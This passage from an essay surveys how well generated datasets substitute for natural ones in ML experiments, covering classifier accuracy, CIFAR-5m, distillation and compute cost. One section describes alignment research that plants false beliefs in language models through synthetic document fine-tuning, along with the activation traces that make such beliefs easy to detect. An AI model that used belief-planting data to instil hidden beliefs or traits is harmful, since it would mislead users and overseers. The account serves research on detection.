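FID, the usual measure of image quality, did not predict these results. It compares the means and covariances of features that a trained network computes from real and generated images, and a lower score means a closer match. BigGAN-deep scored 11.78 and VQ-VAE-2 scored 38.05, yet VQ-VAE-2's images trained the better classifier, so a match in low-order statistics was again a poor guide to what a network could learn.

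VQ-VAE-2 compresses images into short codes and then generates new codes. When Ravuri and Vinyals compressed and restored the real photographs without generating anything, a network trained on the restored versions reached 69.90% accuracy. Compression therefore accounted for about 3 of the 18 points lost, and the rest came from the content of the new pictures.

Generators have improved since then. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) describes training Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, further on ImageNet. A classifier trained on Imagen's pictures reached 64.96% accuracy, or 69.24% when Imagen made them at a higher resolution. The higher score is within about four points of Ravuri and Vinyals's figure for real photographs.

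Generators without this extra training do much worse. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025 on 200 ImageNet categories, with 500 training images in each. The newer the model, the worse a ResNet-50 trained on its pictures tended to do on real photographs. The newer models followed prompts better, but their pictures covered only a small, attractive part of the range of real photographs. Detailed captions written from the real photographs helped, but a researcher without natural data would not have them.

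Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, traced much of the loss to guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on a picture and makes the results less varied. They used fast versions of three generators, which make a picture in a few steps instead of dozens, and trained a small correction to the first step so that it imitated the slower base model with guidance turned off. For the two generators tested on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on real photographs after training on 1,281 generated pictures per category.

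| Fast generator | As released | With the correction | Slow base model, no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein | 8.4% | 34.2% | 37.2% |
| SD-Turbo | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.1% |

In a smaller test with 100 categories, imitating the base model gave 43.2% without guidance and 20.1% with strong guidance. Turning guidance off resembles sampling a language model at a temperature of 1 and helps for the same reason.

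Nobody fitted these generators to ImageNet, so their low scores don't show how well the reply to the data objection could work. An automated researcher would fit a generator to the dataset in question, so the Imagen result is a better guide. Even then, the researcher would need the score on the natural data to know how far off the copy was.

All of these groups tested their classifiers on real photographs. Testing only on generated images could hide a failure. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) demonstrates this with a classifier trained on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. It did badly on real images, which a test on generated images alone would have missed. Normal training wouldn't produce this classifier, so the experiment shows only that real and generated images differ enough for such a classifier to exist.

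### An unlimited supply of training images

A method can behave similarly on a dataset and a generated copy of it even when its scores differ. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) asked whether a network that sees the same 50,000 images 100 times learns about as well as one that sees five million different images once. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they could not train the second network on natural data.

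Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi built CIFAR-5m, the dataset behind some of the kernel results in the previous section. They drew six million images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, labelled them with a separate classifier that was 98.5% accurate, and kept five million for training. They trained each network twice for the same number of steps, once on 50,000 of these images repeated and once on fresh images throughout.

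A network trained on repeated images performed almost as well as one trained on endless fresh images until it had nearly memorised the repeated ones. Nakkiran and colleagues measured the probability that each network gave to wrong labels, and across 500 randomly chosen network designs, the two versions often differed by less than three percentage points. Convolutional networks also learned faster than fully connected ones from endless fresh data, which gives a new explanation of why they generalise better.

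Nakkiran and colleagues checked their substitute by training networks on 50,000 images from one dataset or the other and testing them on both. The table gives the percentage of test images each network got wrong. WideResNet is the larger network, and they also trained it with a stronger form of image alteration.

| Network and training data | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-5m |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
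| ResNet18, CIFAR-5m | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 9.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-5m | 8.8% | 9.7% |

They concluded that the copy was close enough for research purposes. But it did not reproduce scores well, since training on it more than doubled the error on real photographs. Oddly, networks trained on CIFAR-10 also did slightly better on the copy's test images than networks trained on the copy. Wrong labels in the copy may partly explain this.

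Their other check is more convincing because it tested the finding itself on natural data. They combined ImageNet categories into a task of telling hunting dogs from birds, with 155,000 real photographs. Networks trained on 10,000 of these for up to 120 passes did about as well as networks trained on all 155,000 for fewer than eight passes. The task was easy, though, and Nakkiran and colleagues also give a small regression problem, with 20 examples and 1,000 input variables, in which fresh data help a great deal. So the pattern is common in image recognition but is not a general law.

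Because of the data-processing inequality, the five million generated images contain hardly more information about real aeroplanes and cats than the original 50,000. That did not matter here, because the question was about repeated and fresh samples from the same distribution, and any distribution reasonably similar to photographs would do.

### Ranking two methods

Every method usually performs worse on a generated copy than on the original dataset. Two methods keep the same order on the copy if the difference between their drops in performance is smaller than the gap between them on the original.

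In the CIFAR-5m table, training on the copy added 6.0 points to ResNet18's error on real photographs and 5.6 points to WideResNet's. This 0.4-point difference is smaller than the 1.8-point gap between the networks when trained on natural data, so the better network still came out ahead. If penalties typically vary by this much, the copy could reverse the order of two methods that are 0.3 points apart. One pair of networks is weak evidence, but many improvements that researchers test are small.

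Synthetic data can also be used to rank methods even when it doesn't look natural. In *Generative Teaching Networks*, Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to produce images that were effective for training other networks. In each round, they briefly trained a new network on the generator's images and tested it on real ones. They then calculated how each of the generator's weights had affected the test result and adjusted the weights to improve it. The images for CIFAR-10 were unrecognisable to people.

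They used these images to search for good network designs, training a small version of each design for 128 steps. This took about 300 times less computing than the usual 100 passes through the real data. The two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, about 62% of pairs of designs would be in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the half of the designs ranked highest using the generated images, the correlation was 0.56, which would put about 70% of pairs in the right order.

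Generated images were enough for a first screening of network designs. Such and colleagues tried 800 random designs on them, then trained the best one fully on real data. It got 3.84% of test images wrong, against 3.88% for the winner of a search on real data, a difference well within the noise. The search on generated images took 0.67 days on one graphics card, compared with 10 days for the search on real data.

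Rankings depend on a dataset's size as well as its source. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) reports the accuracy of three networks trained on random subsets of real images. With one image per category, the larger networks did worse, with 4.3% for ResNet-18, 3.6% for ResNet-50 and 3.1% for ResNet-101. With 200 images per category, the order was reversed, at 64.2%, 68.8% and 69.1%. Shrinking a dataset to save compute can therefore produce the wrong ranking even if every image is real.

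### Very small synthetic datasets

Dataset distillation is an attempt to replace a large dataset with a tiny synthetic one from which a network learns nearly as much. For CIFAR-10, a distilled set with ten images per category has 100 images instead of 50,000.

One well-known method, MTT, adjusts the synthetic images until training on them changes a network's weights in the same way as training on real images. The resulting images work much better for training the network used to make them than for training other networks. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten synthetic images per category for MTT and two other distillation methods, KIP and IDM. The MTT and KIP figures come from *Generative Dataset Distillation Based on Self-knowledge Distillation* (2025), and the IDM figures come from *Hyperbolic Dataset Distillation* (2025). ConvNet is a small convolutional network.

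| Method | ConvNet | ResNet18 | AlexNet | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 64.3% | 46.4% | 34.2% | 50.3% |
| IDM | 53.0% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| KIP | 47.6% | 36.8% | 24.4% | 42.1% |

The small ConvNet beats ResNet18 by 18 points when both are trained on MTT's images, so a researcher relying on those images would choose the ConvNet. On the full dataset, ResNet18 gets about 95%, and no such small network comes close. The tiny size of the sets probably also contributes to the wrong ranking, since small networks tend to do relatively well on few examples.

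Newer methods transfer better. *Diffusion Models as Dataset Distillation Priors* (2025) tested 50 generated images per category on a 200-category task. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 reached 50.3%, 53.6% and 54.7% accuracy with the generated images, compared with 61.9%, 62.0% and 62.3% with the full data. The networks ranked in the same order on both, but the gap between the smallest and largest was 4.4 points with the generated images and 0.4 with the full data.

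Part of this success comes from soft labels. A hard label names one category, while a soft label is a list of probabilities, such as 70% leopard and 25% jaguar, taken from a teacher network already trained on the full dataset. *DD-Ranking* (2025) attributes most of the reported gains in distillation to soft labels. In its tests, random real images with soft labels beat distilled images in most cases, and a network learned something even from random noise with soft labels. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) also found that random real images with soft labels beat every distillation method it compared in one large family.

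Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tested five distillation methods on ImageNet in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation*. With hard labels and ten images per category, a ResNet-18 reached 5.1% accuracy when trained on random real images and 2.8% when trained on images from SRe2L, an influential distillation method. Only RDED, which cuts the clearest patches out of real photographs, reliably beat random images, reaching 14.3%. Dey and colleagues then improved on RDED by choosing patches whose difficulty suits the available compute.

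Soft labels can also lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Dey and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 100 real images per category, one tuned to pick images of suitable difficulty and one that picked the hardest. Networks trained with hard labels scored 47.2% and 12.8%, while those trained with plentiful soft labels scored 63.3% and 62.1%. An automated researcher testing ways to filter training data would therefore find a large effect with hard labels and almost none with plentiful soft labels, even though the images were the same.

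### Planting a belief with generated documents

Alignment researchers use generated data to study how models come to hold beliefs or unwanted traits. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. The researchers then fine-tune another model on the documents until it accepts the claim. Because they know what they planted, they can check whether a detection tool finds it. However, a tool that works on a planted belief might not work on one learned in ordinary training.

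Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a reason for doubt. They examined 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and calculated the difference between their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, at the first five tokens. When they averaged this difference over 10,000 texts and converted it into words, 20% to 80% of the top words related to the subject of the model's training. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it wrote shifted its text towards the same subject.

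They then had GPT-5 work out what each model had learned. When it could see these differences and ask five questions, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. Without the differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few such traces or none. A detection tool could therefore look excellent on planted beliefs because the planting method makes them easy to find.

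Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. Every document in the set concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by always representing that subject. They tested this by taking the part of the trained model's activations that lay along the difference between the trained and original models, and replacing it with the original model's values. The loss on the planted documents rose, and in two of three models the loss on ordinary web text fell.

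Minder and colleagues next mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 documents. Adding only 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 80,000 the model's steered output was about as unrelated to the planted subject as before fine-tuning. In Llama 3.2 1B the traces vanished with the smallest addition, but fine-tuning also instilled the false claims less firmly. This weakening was much smaller in the other two models. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while the model still learns the planted claims. They add that other artefacts may remain, such as hidden traits that a generator can pass to models trained on its output.

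### What a run on a copy costs

Training on a full-size copy of a dataset saves no compute, and generating the copy takes additional compute. Bartkowiak and colleagues measured a speed of 0.57 seconds per picture for FLUX.2-klein's slow base model. At that speed, generating a full copy of ImageNet takes about 200 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Their corrected fast version would take about 36 hours. Ravuri and Vinyals trained their classifier in 10 hours on eight much older chips, or 80 chip-hours, so generating the copy with the slow model would take more compute than that training run.

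The same holds for text when the generator is large. A model with N parameters is usually estimated to need about 2N operations to process a token and 6N to train on it. Writing the training text with a generator ten times the size of the network under test would then take over three times as much compute as training the network on it. A company could reuse the generated text in many experiments, but it could also reuse the natural text it already has.

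Smaller or denser data could reduce the compute each run needs, but the evidence from distillation is discouraging. Dey and colleagues trained a network on the full ImageNet for only as many steps as the run on ten images per category took. It reached 41.9% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for RDED's carefully chosen patches with hard labels. Soft labels close much of the gap, but they require a teacher already trained on the full dataset.

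The teaching generator of Such and colleagues saved compute because they spread the compute it required over hundreds of comparisons. But short runs are also possible with natural data. Ranking the better designs after three passes through the real images worked almost as well as using the generated images, with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.56, and took about nine times as long. The fair saving is therefore a factor of nine rather than 300, and it applies to screening designs for one small image task.

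Other experiments need a known generator, despite its drawbacks. A language model gives an exact probability to every text it writes, so a researcher can calculate the lowest loss that any network could reach on its output. For the earlier toy language, that loss is 2.74 bits per text, so a network that scores 2.90 bits has 0.16 bits left to learn. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for natural text. Alignment researchers also use known answers when they plant a belief in a model to test a detection tool.

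These experiments require extra compute. Nakkiran and colleagues trained on fresh images for the same number of steps as on repeated ones, so each comparison took two full training runs, in addition to generating six million images.
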